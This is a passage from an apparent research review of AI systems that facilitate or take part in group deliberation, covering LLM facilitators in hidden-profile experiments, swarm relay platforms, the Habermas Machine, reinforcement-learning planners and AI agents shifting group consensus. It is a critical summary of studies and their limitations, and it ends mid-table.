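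The private version may have worked in a different way. After adjusting for how much they talked, its groups repeated facts already known to every member about half as often as unaided groups did. Córdova and colleagues suggest that a private message may lead a member to take seriously a fact that goes against her first preference. Members rated the shared facilitator higher on every question, by 0.25 to 0.56 points on a five-point scale, with the largest gap on whether they felt they were collaborating with it. Some members of the private groups disliked getting messages that differed from their colleagues', and no one in them could see what had influenced the others' votes.

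The trial compared a bundle of three interventions with no intervention, which makes it hard to say what worked. Nearly everyone in the facilitated groups saw a summary, but only 22% of members in the private version and 59% in the shared version saw a nudge, perhaps because members of these small groups already contributed fairly equally. No condition delivered summaries alone or gave groups a simple written reminder to share what they knew, so the value of adapting to the conversation remains uncertain. The researchers also excluded 48 groups under rules they had set in advance, 42 of them because someone did not vote. These exclusions would distort the comparison if facilitation affected who stayed to the end.

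The task was also easier than many hidden-profile tasks. Each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so one member of each group started with reason to prefer the right one and could argue for it. The differing preferences also made the group unlikely to agree in the first minute. Unaided groups were correct a third of the time, about what they would have achieved by adopting one member's initial preference at random. It is not known how the facilitator would perform in a standing team, where people know each other and some have authority over others, or in spoken discussion, where software has less time to draft a message and discard it.

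### A larger trial without better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues set a harder problem, the city task, in which every member's facts favoured the same wrong city. They recruited 1,475 people and formed 281 groups of five decision makers, and each group had ten minutes. In one condition, a message at the start told the group that people might hold different information and should share all of it. In another, a sixth person acted as facilitator, and in a third, GPT-4o did. Human and LLM facilitators got the same brief, and neither had any facts about the cities.

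| Condition | Groups | Additional facts shared, compared with no facilitation | Every member added a new fact | Majority chose the best city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitation | 70 | (baseline) | 39% | 31% |
| One-time message | 71 | 1.3 (not significant) | 44% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 70 | 0.4 (not significant) | 47% | 30% |
| LLM facilitator | 70 | 2.9 | 61% | 23% |

Groups with the LLM facilitator shared more of the 30 available facts than groups in any other condition, and their discussions did not run longer. The LLM seems to have worked mainly by getting silent members to speak. In an average discussion, it addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. The least active member of each group contributed more, while the most active contributed about as much as before.

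None of this improved the decisions. The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42), and the LLM's groups did slightly worse than unaided ones. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so their results are weak evidence of what a trained professional would achieve. The one-time message is a more useful comparison because it costs almost nothing. Its estimated effect was nearly half that of the LLM, but was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

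The additional facts apparently did not change which city the discussion favoured. Alsobay and colleagues scored each city on the facts its group had mentioned, with one point added for each positive fact and one subtracted for each negative fact. By this score, the best city came out ahead in 60% of unaided groups and 63% of groups with the LLM. Most groups in both conditions had therefore mentioned enough facts to choose correctly, but most chose a different city. They may have given more weight to facts about the city that everyone initially preferred. In a statistical model of the choices, a one-point change in that city's score was associated with the choice between it and the best city almost twice as strongly as a one-point change in the best city's score.

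### Why the results differ

Chance is a poor explanation on its own. The shared facilitator in the hiring task raised the rate of correct decisions by 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 44. In the city task the LLM lowered it by about 9 points, with an interval from a loss of 23 to a gain of 6. If both facilitators had the same true effect, a gap this large would occur about once in a hundred such pairs of trials. But the trials differed in almost everything else:

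| | Hiring task | City task |
|---|---|---|
| Decision makers per group | 3 | 5 |
| Initial preferences | Each member's facts favoured a different candidate | Everyone's facts favoured the same wrong city |
| Rule for the best option | Stated in the instructions | Members judged what counted as a pro or con |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| When the facilitator spoke | When a score exceeded 70 | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed |
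| Challenge to early agreement | Yes | No |
| What counted as correct | All members voted for the best option | Most members reported that the group had chosen it |

The last row probably explains much of the difference between the two tasks' results. In the hiring task, half of the unaided groups failed to reach a unanimous vote, so a facilitator could raise the score by helping divided groups agree. The city task offered almost no such opportunity, because in about 90% of groups every member reported the same decision. Among groups that agreed, the hiring results resemble the city results. Facilitated groups knew somewhat more but were about as likely to be right as unaided groups.

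The initial preferences matter for the same reason. A split hiring group contained someone whose information favoured A, and getting her to speak could shift the discussion toward A. In a city group, a quiet member encouraged to speak would usually be another person who had come in preferring the wrong city. She might know a fact that counted against that city, but she would not be arguing from that fact.

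A devil's advocate might have helped in the city task, where early agreement was the main danger. The LLM in that task was told to elicit facts and keep score, but it had no instruction to question a preference that everyone shared. This difference is the most interesting one for a designer because it is easy to change. The hiring trial supports the idea only indirectly, since it did not test the devil's advocate separately.

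The difference in models is harder to assess. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4o and may have written better messages. However, GPT-4o did draw out facts, and the human facilitators did not improve the decisions either, which suggests that the task or the brief was the problem. Group size could help or hurt, because five people have more information to pool but each has less time to speak.

Neither trial isolated the effect of timing. To test it, researchers would have to give comparable groups the same kinds of message from the same model, sent at scored moments in some groups and at fixed intervals in others. Without such a test, the hiring result supports facilitation as a package but provides little evidence about whether choosing the moment improves decisions.

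### Other ways to choose the moment

A facilitator can wait for people to tell it that something is wrong. In *From Divergence to Consensus*, thirty students worked in pairs, over 75 sessions, with an LLM that drafted a compromise between their opinions. Each student accepted or rejected the draft. After a rejection, the software asked for reasons, and the LLM chose one of five strategies for its next attempt: clarify a misunderstanding, summarise, stress common ground, propose a compromise, or rephrase the question. The researchers calculated how similar the drafts were to the students' opinions only afterwards, so this measure did not influence the timing.

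Waiting for a rejection makes timing simple and avoids unwanted interruptions, but it depends on people noticing the problem. Members of a hidden-profile group who all prefer the wrong option would accept the first draft. A designer could instead have the software step in when successive messages closely resemble each other, for example. The software would still need some way to distinguish a group that is repeating itself from one that has good reason to agree.

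In *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an LLM checks the conversation after each turn for eight kinds of breakdown: conflict, uncertainty, an underspecified plan, a forgotten constraint, drift away from the goal, a discussion loop, unequal participation, and a risky commitment. If it finds one but the members are already sorting the problem out, the system stays silent. Otherwise it selects written instructions for that kind of breakdown and produces a short message.

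They tested it on 3,244 moments from conversations. Most came from real discussions of software issues and transcripts of meetings, and 800 were synthetic. Half the moments were labelled as ones where an agent should speak. No live group took part, and another LLM judged the results. With GPT-5.4, the system spoke at 39% of the moments labelled for silence, whereas the same model without the procedure, a fairly weak baseline, replied every time. The system also stayed silent at about 28% of the moments labelled for intervention, although the judge found most of those silences acceptable.

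The even split between the two labels makes these rates look better than they might in use. If only one turn in twenty of a real meeting called for intervention and the same rates held, the system would speak about 41 times in 100 turns, 37 of them at moments that should be labelled for silence. The judge applied a more lenient standard and rated the system's behaviour appropriate at 90% of the moments labelled for silence. But it rated each moment separately, so its ratings could not reflect how people would feel about receiving 40 messages in an afternoon.

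Breakdown detection is also better suited to visible trouble than to a hidden profile, where the discussion may go smoothly because nobody has mentioned the facts that would disrupt it. The closest of the eight categories is risky commitment, in which a group moves to a decision before it has dealt with important assumptions. To recognise this in Ana, Ben and Carla's case, the model would have to flag a friendly exchange as possibly missing information.

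In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) start from people's reasons for speaking. They first tried the field's usual method, predicting the next speaker from recent messages. GPT-4o was right 70% of the time when the last message addressed a particular person, but only 12% of the time when anyone could speak next, which is no better than guessing. So they asked 24 people to review their own group chats and explain why they had spoken or held back. From the answers, they identified eight considerations, including relevance, urgency, whether something was missing from the discussion, and whether others had had a chance to talk.

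Their agent generates a few short candidate remarks, the "thoughts" of the title, whenever someone posts or after ten seconds of silence. An LLM rates each remark from 1 to 5 against the eight considerations, and the software averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. It then multiplies the result by 1.02 for every step since the agent last spoke, so the agent becomes readier to talk the longer it stays silent. If the model gives a remark a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3, the average is 3.6. An agent with a threshold of 3.59 could post the remark at once, while one with a threshold of 4.09 would have to stay silent for seven steps first (3.6 × 1.02⁷ ≈ 4.14). The agent keeps remarks that fall short and can use them later if the conversation returns to the subject. When someone has asked another person a question, the agent has to pass a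 separate threshold before it interrupts.

This design suits an AI member that contributes its own ideas better than it suits a facilitator. Liu and colleagues developed it for casual conversation, where a good remark is relevant and original. In a hiring panel, a facilitator's most useful remark may be a routine question to the person who has not spoken. A designer could change the list of considerations to reflect this. Córdova and colleagues mention modelled motives and breakdown detection as possible improvements on their own threshold.

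### What bad timing costs

A threshold implies a judgement about the relative cost of two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the group needs an intervention now, *B* the benefit of speaking if it does, and *C* the cost of speaking if it does not. Speaking is worthwhile on average when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The hiring facilitator's scores are an LLM's ratings against a verbal guide, not probabilities. If they were probabilities, its threshold of 70 would be right when a needless interruption does 2.3 times as much harm as a useful one does good. The researchers did not measure *B* or *C*, and both vary within a meeting. A nudge that brings out the deciding fact is very valuable, but the same nudge two minutes later may only irritate people.

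The city experiment gives some idea of what happens when a facilitator says too much. In an average ten-minute discussion, the LLM posted seven messages of 79 words each, more than 500 words in total. Human facilitators posted nine messages of nine words each. Members rated both as generally undistracting, but the LLM scored 0.38 points worse on a five-point scale, and some people complained of repetition, losing the flow of the conversation and feeling rushed. Reading the facilitator's messages also left less time for weighing the facts, though Alsobay and colleagues could not say whether this affected any decision.

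People reacted differently to being singled out. One member said that the facilitator had reminded them to start sharing, while another felt pressured. Alsobay and colleagues cite earlier work in which people explained away uncomfortable feedback from an AI facilitator, so a nudge that succeeds the first time may make the next one less effective. Private messages would spare people the embarrassment, but they would introduce the secrecy that some members of the hiring groups disliked.

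People also object to an agent that says too little. Liu and colleagues had six pairs of people chat with three versions of their agent. Six of the twelve participants preferred the moderately active version, four preferred the one that talked almost constantly, and two preferred the most reserved, which seven participants rated the worst. The sample was small, and the conversations were about hobbies and weekends, where silence seems unfriendly. Committee members might well rank the versions differently.

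Liu and colleagues set their thresholds by trial and error and suggest that a system could learn them from users' feedback instead. That would probably make the facilitator less annoying but not necessarily more useful, since satisfaction was a poor guide to how well the hiring groups decided.

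## Systems that relay ideas, draft statements or rearrange the group

A facilitator influences a group by speaking to it. Other systems relay selected ideas among members of a large group, write the statement the group will vote on, or change who interacts with whom. Researchers have tested all three designs on people, in one case on several thousand. However, the comparisons they used vary widely, and the studies of relay systems lack the most useful one.

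### Carrying points between small rooms

When more than about seven people talk together, each person gets less time to speak and waits longer to reply, and a chat among fifty tends to become a series of announcements. Unanimous AI, an American company, sells a platform called Thinkscape that splits a large group into rooms of about four to seven people and puts AI agents in each room to connect it with the others. The company calls this method conversational swarm intelligence, or more recently Hyperchat AI, and compares it to a school of fish, in which each fish reacts only to its neighbours but the whole school turns together.

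*Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023) describes two agents per room. An observer agent sends batches of the chat to an LLM, which picks out new suggestions, reasons for and against earlier ones, and signs of how strongly each speaker feels. A surrogate agent voices points from another room in the first person, as if it were a member. In that early version, points moved between neighbouring rooms. *Hyperchat and Hypervideo* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which any point can go to any room, and a matching engine favours points likely to challenge what people in that room believe. The company says that surrogates pass on only what people have said and add no opinions.

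Suppose that among the sixty residents discussing a bus route in twelve rooms, Dina, a nurse in room 1, wants to keep the last bus and offers a way to pay for it. Her point might travel like this:

| Where the point is | Its form there | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dina's message in room 1 | She needs the last bus because her shift ends at eleven, but evening buses could run hourly instead of half-hourly | |
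| The system's database | Keep the last bus, because night workers need it (strong conviction) | The LLM has dropped her offer |
| The surrogate's message in room 5 | We really have to keep the last bus, since night workers depend on it | "Really" now stands for Dina's strength of feeling |
| The database, after Omar in room 5 replies that night passengers should pay for it | Charge a higher fare on late buses | Omar's condition has become a separate proposal |
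| The surrogate's message in room 9 | What about a higher fare on the late buses? | The night workers have disappeared |

Room 9 now debates a charge that Dina would have to pay, without hearing of the hourly service that might have saved the money. No agent made anything up. The LLM selected what to store, the matching engine selected where to send it, and each surrogate put it into new words. Nobody in room 9 can ask Dina what she meant, or tell whether the surrogate is speaking for one person or for thirty. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, surrogates adjust their wording and emphasis to convey the strength of feeling in other rooms, but that is a poor substitute for a headcount. (Experiments on how summaries distort a discussion belong with the biases such systems learn.)

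Choosing to relay challenging points is sensible. It works like a devil's advocate with real people's reasons, and in a hidden profile it could bring a fact that one person holds to rooms where people have agreed without it. However, none of the relay studies described here used a hidden profile.

The platform also infers the group's decision from its messages. In the 2023 study, 81 Republican voters in 15 rooms spent six minutes forecasting which of six presidential candidates the American public would support most. After every five messages in a room, or at most 15 seconds after a new one, an LLM rated each person's preference for each candidate from −3 to +3. It gave a 0 to any candidate the person had not mentioned. The candidate with the highest average won, without a vote.

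This differs from a majority vote. If three people in a room of five mildly favour A (+1 each) and two strongly favour B (+3 each), A averages 0.6 and B averages 1.2, so B wins. The method gives more weight to people who write emphatically and none to those who agree silently. Rosenberg and colleagues checked the ratings by hand and judged them highly accurate, but the same company's software relays the arguments and calculates the result, so a misreading by the LLM could affect both.

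### What the relay studies compare

*Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), for example, reports a pilot in fantasy football, where contestants choose real players within a budget and score points for how those players perform. Over 11 weeks, 25 to 30 fans a week picked five players alone in a survey, then five together in Thinkscape, with four minutes for each position. The groups averaged 86.8 points, compared with 77.2 for the median individual (p = 0.020), and did better than 66% of the survey respondents.

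But the same people had already worked through the choices on their own, so the group chat was a second attempt, and no group chatted without the agents. The pilot also compared the groups with a line-up made of the most popular survey pick for each position. That line-up averaged 74.2 points, worse than the median individual. It was an easy benchmark to beat because combining popular picks ignores the trade-offs of a fixed budget.

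The other studies have the same gap:

| Task | Result with the relay | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy football | 86.8 points | 77.2 for the median individual |
| Intelligence test | 80.5% correct | 45.7% for individuals, 64.1% for simulated voting |
| Guessing the gumballs in a jar | 12% error | 55% for individuals, 25% for pooled survey answers |
| Brainstorming | 75% of participants preferred it | One chat room of about 75 people |
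| Forecasting 50 basketball games | 62% correct | 50% implied by the betting odds |

The intelligence test comes closest to isolating the agents' effect. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) gave groups of about 35 people the visual puzzles of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. To estimate how much of the improvement came from combining answers alone, they drew individuals' answer sheets at random into simulated subgroups, took the most popular answer in each, and then the most popular answer across subgroups. This raised the score from 45.7% to 64.1%, so voting alone could account for 18 of the 35 points gained. The other 16 came from conversation and relay together. The comparison can't separate the two, because the simulated members never talked, and five people in a chat can explain a puzzle to each other without an agent.

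To find out what the relay adds, researchers would need to run rooms of the same size, with the same time and the same way of combining answers, but with the surrogates switched off. Related work studies how well separate small groups do when someone pools their answers. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) uses groups of three LLM agents, instructed to write messages of about seven words to match those people wrote in the original chat rooms. If separate rooms whose members talk to each other do nearly as well as connected ones, the relay isn't worth the distortion it introduces.

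Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues ran a live comparison of brainstorming formats in 2025, reported in *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI*. Two groups of about 75 people looked for new uses for traffic cones and toilet plungers. Each group did one task in a single chat room and the other in Thinkscape, where small rooms received points from other rooms every 30 to 60 seconds. The second group used the two formats in the opposite order from the first. On each of the seven survey questions, between 66% and 88% of respondents favoured Thinkscape. The paper does not measure how many ideas people had or how good they were. A chat room of 75 is so unpleasant that people might have preferred any arrangement of small rooms. The statistical test also treats the 147 survey answers as independent, although they came from only two groups.

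The company's papers summarise earlier studies that did measure behaviour, comparing the relay with a single large chat room. In groups of 48, people using the relay contributed 51% more content than those in a single room, and the gap between the most and least talkative was 37% smaller. Splitting people into smaller rooms could produce both effects without a relay.

*Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test of the relay's accuracy. Groups of 25 to 30 basketball fans predicted 62% of 50 games correctly against the betting spread. A one-sided test, which counts only the chance of doing this well by luck, gave p = 0.059, and a two-sided test gives about 0.12. Accuracy rose to 68% (p = 0.017) after the researchers left out the 12 games with the slowest conversation, of which the groups must have got about five right.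 A user could reasonably treat a slow discussion as a warning, but that rule needs testing on new games. Unanimous AI's announcement, *New Study*, compares the 62% with 55% for the prediction market Polymarket, a difference of three or four games, and concludes that teams using Thinkscape can be more accurate.

Unanimous AI ran a stronger experiment in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026), which tested a different kind of agent, one that searches the web and contributes facts to the discussion. Half the rooms of four or five baseball fans, chosen at random, had the agent, and the halves swapped after every question. Rooms predicted the winner 76.4% of the time with the agent and 60.0% without it (p = 0.050), and their average forecasting error was a quarter lower with it (p = 0.006). In a model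 that also included forecasts of total runs, the effect on error was almost the same size but less certain (p = 0.073), and the agent did not improve the run forecasts. No room got the same facts on a plain web page, so the benefit may come more from the information than from an agent joining the conversation.

The same design would be harder to apply to a relay. A scouting agent affects one room, so each room gives a separate result. Because a relay connects the rooms, researchers would have to switch it on or off for a whole network of 25 people or more, and each network would give only one result per question.

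No independent test of the relay with people seems to have appeared. Three of the football pilot's four authors work for Unanimous AI, as do three of the brainstorming study's six, and the other authors are at Carnegie Mellon University. That does not make the results wrong. Splitting a crowd into small rooms is very probably better than one enormous chat, but the studies provide little evidence that the agents are responsible for the improvement.

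### Drafting a statement the group can accept

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built, leaves out conversation altogether. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who wrote about how people reach mutual understanding through communication. Members of a small group write to the machine, and it writes a statement of their common ground. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, set out the procedure, which takes about 15 minutes per question:

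1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. An LLM drafts a number of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, the reward model, uses each member's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each candidate. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each member.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The group sees the leading candidates and ranks them for real.
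5. Members write critiques of the winner, and the system drafts and selects again with the critiques in hand.
6. After ranking the new drafts, members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule in step 4 can be the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. If one candidate beats every other, it wins. (If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method uses the size of the majorities to settle the matter.) Suppose the reward model predicts these rankings for a group of five:

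| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Lower the age | Lower it for local elections only | Keep it at 18 |
| Two | Keep it at 18 | Lower it for local elections only | Lower the age |
| One | Lower it for local elections only | Keep it at 18 | Lower the age |

The local-elections statement beats each of the others by three to two, although only one member ranks it first. The machine finds compromises in this way, but the outcome depends on predictions of people's lower choices, which a short opinion may barely reveal. If the model had wrongly swapped the second and third choices of one member in the top row, "Keep it at 18" would have won both of its comparisons by three to two. The members' real ranking can correct such a mistake only if they see the better statement.

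Tessler and colleagues report that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to get people to endorse the statements. An ordinary chatbot instructed to find common ground would not include such an election.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024) reports the main tests, which had 5,734 participants. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at just over 56% according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The machine took seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. Revised statements won more approval than first drafts, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people had put in.

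Groups were less divided after the process than before it. In a comparison reported in the *Science* article, people only shared their opinions with one another and did not become less divided, so exposure to other views is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The relay studies lack this kind of evidence. The researchers repeated the exercise with a representative sample of the British population, and groups again shifted towards a common position on some topics.

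The machine's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but its revised statements gave minorities extra weight, possibly because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. Some committees would welcome this extra weight and others would object, and in principle a designer can change it by adjusting the voting rule. Experiments with a predecessor of the machine compared rules ranging from one that counted everyone's predicted approval equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied member.

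### Why it works in rounds, and what its critics say

The relay adapts about every minute, while the Habermas Machine waits for everyone to finish writing, produces a text, and waits again. It needs an opinion from each member before it can predict that member's ranking. Members also have to rank the same texts for their votes to be comparable, which would be impossible if the draft changed whenever someone typed.

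The other constraint is people's time, since the machine takes only seconds. *Habermolt* (2026), a proposal to let AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, points out that participants in systems like this one still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Faster drafting doesn't reduce that work, and a continuously changing statement would add to it.

Rounds also give members some control, because they see the statement before it is final and can say what is wrong with it. Dina, by contrast, never saw what the surrogates turned her message into. But a member of a Habermas Machine group who changes her mind after reading the draft has to wait for the next stage to say so, and she cannot question the person whose argument persuaded her.

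Several critics object to the goal rather than the procedure. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises three of their papers from 2025. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own idea of deliberation, because Habermas did not think discussion should be organised to produce agreement. Palomo Hernández argues that the optimisation target, the training data and the voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that such technical fixes take the politics out of public questions and weaken the bodies that mediate between citizens and the state.

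Volpe's objection has a practical side that does not depend on Habermas. The machine selects statements by predicted agreement, so if Ana, Ben and Carla gave it their opinions, a statement in favour of office B, the worse choice, would win easily. Carla might mention that A is ready to move into, but selecting for agreement does little to preserve a fact that only one person raised and that counts against what everyone wants. She could raise it again at the critique stage if she realised that it mattered.

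The published tests cannot show how often this would happen because they used social and political questions, which usually have no correct answer. For such questions, a statement most people can live with is clearly useful. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics and argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Whether it does so seems a fair test for any particular use, since a council could use the statement either to start discussion at a meeting or to avoid holding the meeting.

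Tessler and colleagues make fairly limited claims. They leave gathering opinions and managing live discussion to other systems or human moderators, and they acknowledge that the unpredictability of language models could undermine the result's legitimacy.

### Changing who deals with whom

The precursors of today's planners were simple bots that Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis put into online networks of people. The bots followed rules that the researchers had written. In their 2017 experiment, each person had to pick a colour that differed from their neighbours' colours. Bots that occasionally chose at random helped groups finish sooner, because a random move could break up an arrangement in which everyone was stuck. In 2020, their bots changed people's connections instead, and cooperation increased.

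Later planners learned their own rules through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its parameters to favour actions that earn higher rewards. This takes far more attempts than human volunteers could provide, so designers train the planner on simulated people.

McKee and colleagues (2023) trained a planner in simulation to recommend making or breaking links between players in a cooperation game, and tested it with 208 people in 13 groups. By the end, 77.7% of choices were cooperative, compared with 42.8% in groups whose links stayed fixed. Earlier strategies had mostly isolated uncooperative players, but this planner tended to move them into small neighbourhoods of cooperative people, a gentler approach that its designers had not programmed.

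In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) gave a planner control over money instead of links. Four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round the planner divides some or all of the pool among them, and each player decides how much to return and keeps the rest. The returned amount grows by 40% and goes back into the pool, which cannot exceed 200.

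If the planner gives everyone 50, each player has to return about 36 to refill the pool and can keep about 14. A player who returns nothing keeps all 50, and the pool drops to about 150. The group does best over 40 rounds if everyone keeps returning enough, but in any single round each player earns more by keeping everything.

The obvious ways of dividing the pool fail in different ways. Koster and colleagues described a family of them with one formula:

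player's allocation = *w* × (equal share of the pool) + (1 − *w*) × (share in proportion to what the player returned last round)

With *w* = 1, every player gets the same amount whatever they return, so people stop returning money and the pool usually runs out. With *w* = 0, a player who returns nothing once gets nothing from then on. Under that rule, 60% of the human games lasted to the end, but none still had all four players taking part.

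The researchers recorded several hundred games under rules of this kind and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then trained the planner on these simulated players, rewarding it for the total amount that players kept, and tested it on 40 new human groups. Players kept about 150% more in total than under the best of the fixed rules. Although the planner's reward did not include equality, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 for the proportional rule. When players returned nothing, the planner cut them off, typically for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full.

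That description was clear enough for the researchers to write a simple rule of their own. They kept the formula and set *w* = (*R*/200)²², where *R* is the size of the pool. The high power makes the rule strict until the pool is almost full. At 180 units, *w* is about 0.10, so nearly all of the allocation depends on what players returned. At 190 it is about 0.32, and at 200 everyone gets an equal share.

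In a second experiment, groups earned as much under the simple rule as under the planner, with less inequality. The team then retrained the planner on data from 453 more groups and compared it with the simple rule again, using 80 groups for each. Groups earned somewhat more under the new planner, but inequality was higher. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, finding it fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again.

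That preference may have come more from knowing the rule than from what the rule did. Participants received an explanation of the simple rule, but the planner's policy was a neural network that nobody could explain in the same way. Either is a good reason to use the trained planner as a research tool and give groups the rule learned from it. A manager who moves staff between project teams could defend such a rule to them more easily than a network's recommendation.

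### When real groups differ from simulated ones

A system trained with reinforcement learning in simulation learns whatever actions earn the most reward from simulated people, including actions that work only because the simulation is wrong. For example, a seating planner might learn to move people every ten minutes if its simulated participants never mind leaving a conversation halfway through.

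Koster and colleagues largely avoided the problem. Their imitation players, trained on data from people playing the same game, accurately predicted how new groups would respond, even to rules absent from the training data. The team also tested whether the effect would wear off as people got used to the planner. In 80 more groups that each played three games in a row, earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner but fell under the proportional rule.

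These conditions would be hard to reproduce in a meeting. Players could not talk to one another, made one decision per round, and saw its result immediately. The planner was rewarded for the outcome the researchers cared about, whereas a planner for a hiring panel would need some proxy for a good choice. The researchers also discarded games in which anyone dropped out, about 10% of the total, which a committee could not do with meetings that someone left early.

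Simulations that do not start from human data are a weaker guide to how people will behave. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, extended the shared-pool problem to networks in which each person belongs to several pools. Their simulated people switch strategies using a mathematical rule based on how much each strategy earns. In one kind of network, the trained planner brought cooperation to nearly 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. The paper also derives simpler rules from the planner, as Koster and colleagues did. Those rules are worth trying on people, but the near-total cooperation has so far been shown only in simulation, and real players hold grudges, misread instructions and in some cases enjoy defecting.

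A group of LLM agents is the natural way to simulate a discussion, because the agents can argue with each other. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) tested how well such groups reproduce real ones. Each agent started from the answer that one real participant had given before the discussion, because an unrestricted model would have solved the task much better than people did. The simulated groups improved somewhat more often than the human groups and reached full agreement far more often. Simulated groups improved in 60.7% of cases with a chat model and 85.3% with a reasoning model.

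A planner or facilitator trained on groups like these would learn that people quickly come to agree with one another. It might then end the discussion too soon, or do too little to draw out a member who still disagrees. It could also look very successful in testing, since its simulated groups would nearly always finish in agreement.

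## What changes when AI agents are members of the group

LLM agents that talk only to each other tend to agree quickly. When several of them join a group of people, they may agree with each other from the start, because agents running on the same model describe things in similar ways. Experiments with people suggest that an AI member can change the words a group uses and how safe its members feel speaking up, even if it only speaks and replies like everyone else.

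### Forty rounds with one ambiguous shape

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 play a game with no right answer. Everyone saw the same tangram, an ambiguous figure made of flat geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, software paired the players at random, and each player wrote one English sentence describing the figure. Partners then saw each other's sentences and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. People earned more money for higher scores.

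The human participants were students at Chinese universities. The researchers told them that a partner might be a person or an AI, but not whether their session contained any agents. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an openly available model that can interpret images, and had instructions to maximise their own scores.

To measure consensus, the researchers averaged the similarity between the final descriptions of every pair of players:

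| Agents in the group of 24 | Consensus score | Change from the all-human group | Share of pairs made up of two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | | 0% |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.75 | +8.0% | 1% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.53 | −23.1% | 10% |
| 12 (50%) | 0.59 | −14.5% | 24% |
| 18 (75%) | 0.725 | +4% | 55% |

Chen and colleagues see three different processes here. When there were only a few agents, they adapted to the people and helped them agree. When agents made up a third or half of the group, neither side fully adapted to the other. When they made up three quarters, the group agreed again, but on the agents' terms.

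The dip and recovery alone would be poor evidence for this, because a changing mix of people and agents could produce both without anyone crossing over. Suppose the average similarity is 0.7 between two people's descriptions, 0.8 between two agents' descriptions, and 0.4 between a person's and an agent's, regardless of how many agents are in the group. The score would then be 0.57 with 8 or 12 agents and 0.64 with 18. With 18 agents, most of the pairs in the average consist of two agents, and only 5% consist of two people.

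Other measurements show that in every group with at least eight agents, people moved significantly further towards the agents' opening descriptions than the agents moved towards the people's. With three agents, the agents moved further than the people did, but with so few agents that difference could have arisen by chance.

The descriptions also changed. In the group with 3 agents, the lasting vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit". In the group with 18, it was "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". A separate LLM rated how much each late description compared the figure to something in the real world, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.80 in the first group and 0.05 in the second. If the six people in the second group had kept making such comparisons at the first group's rate, its average would have been about 0.2, so most of them must have stopped.

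The experiment's main weakness is its small number of groups. It had 127 people in eight conditions, which works out to one group of 24 players per condition. The paper's very small p-values can reflect only variation within groups, among players who had spent 40 rounds copying one another. Nobody knows how much two all-human groups would differ, so the 8% gain from adding a few agents could be ordinary variation between groups. The dip when agents made up one third of the group is better supported because it appeared again in two more groups with the same model and share of agents, although those agents had slightly different instructions.

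### Why the agents' descriptions spread

Before any interaction, two agents' descriptions were already much more alike than two people's. Suppose a group has 16 people, split evenly among four initial ideas (a rabbit, a dancer, a boat and a chair), and 8 agents that all start with triangles. Someone who writes "rabbit" will match 3 of the 23 possible partners. If she switches to triangles, she will match 8. The agents' description matches the most partners even though people outnumber agents two to one, and the agents have not had to coordinate or persuade anyone.

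With 3 agents and 21 people spread over the same four ideas, answering "rabbit" matches about four others and answering "triangles" matches three, so there is no reason to switch from "rabbit" to "triangles".

The agents also changed less, so people did most of the adjusting. In the first 20 rounds, people took up more of their partners' wording than agents did. After that, people repeated themselves more, while the agents' behaviour changed much less between the two halves.

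Chen and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the agents while keeping their share at one third:

| Agents | Consensus score | Influence on ideas relative to influence on words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.53 | 0.60 |
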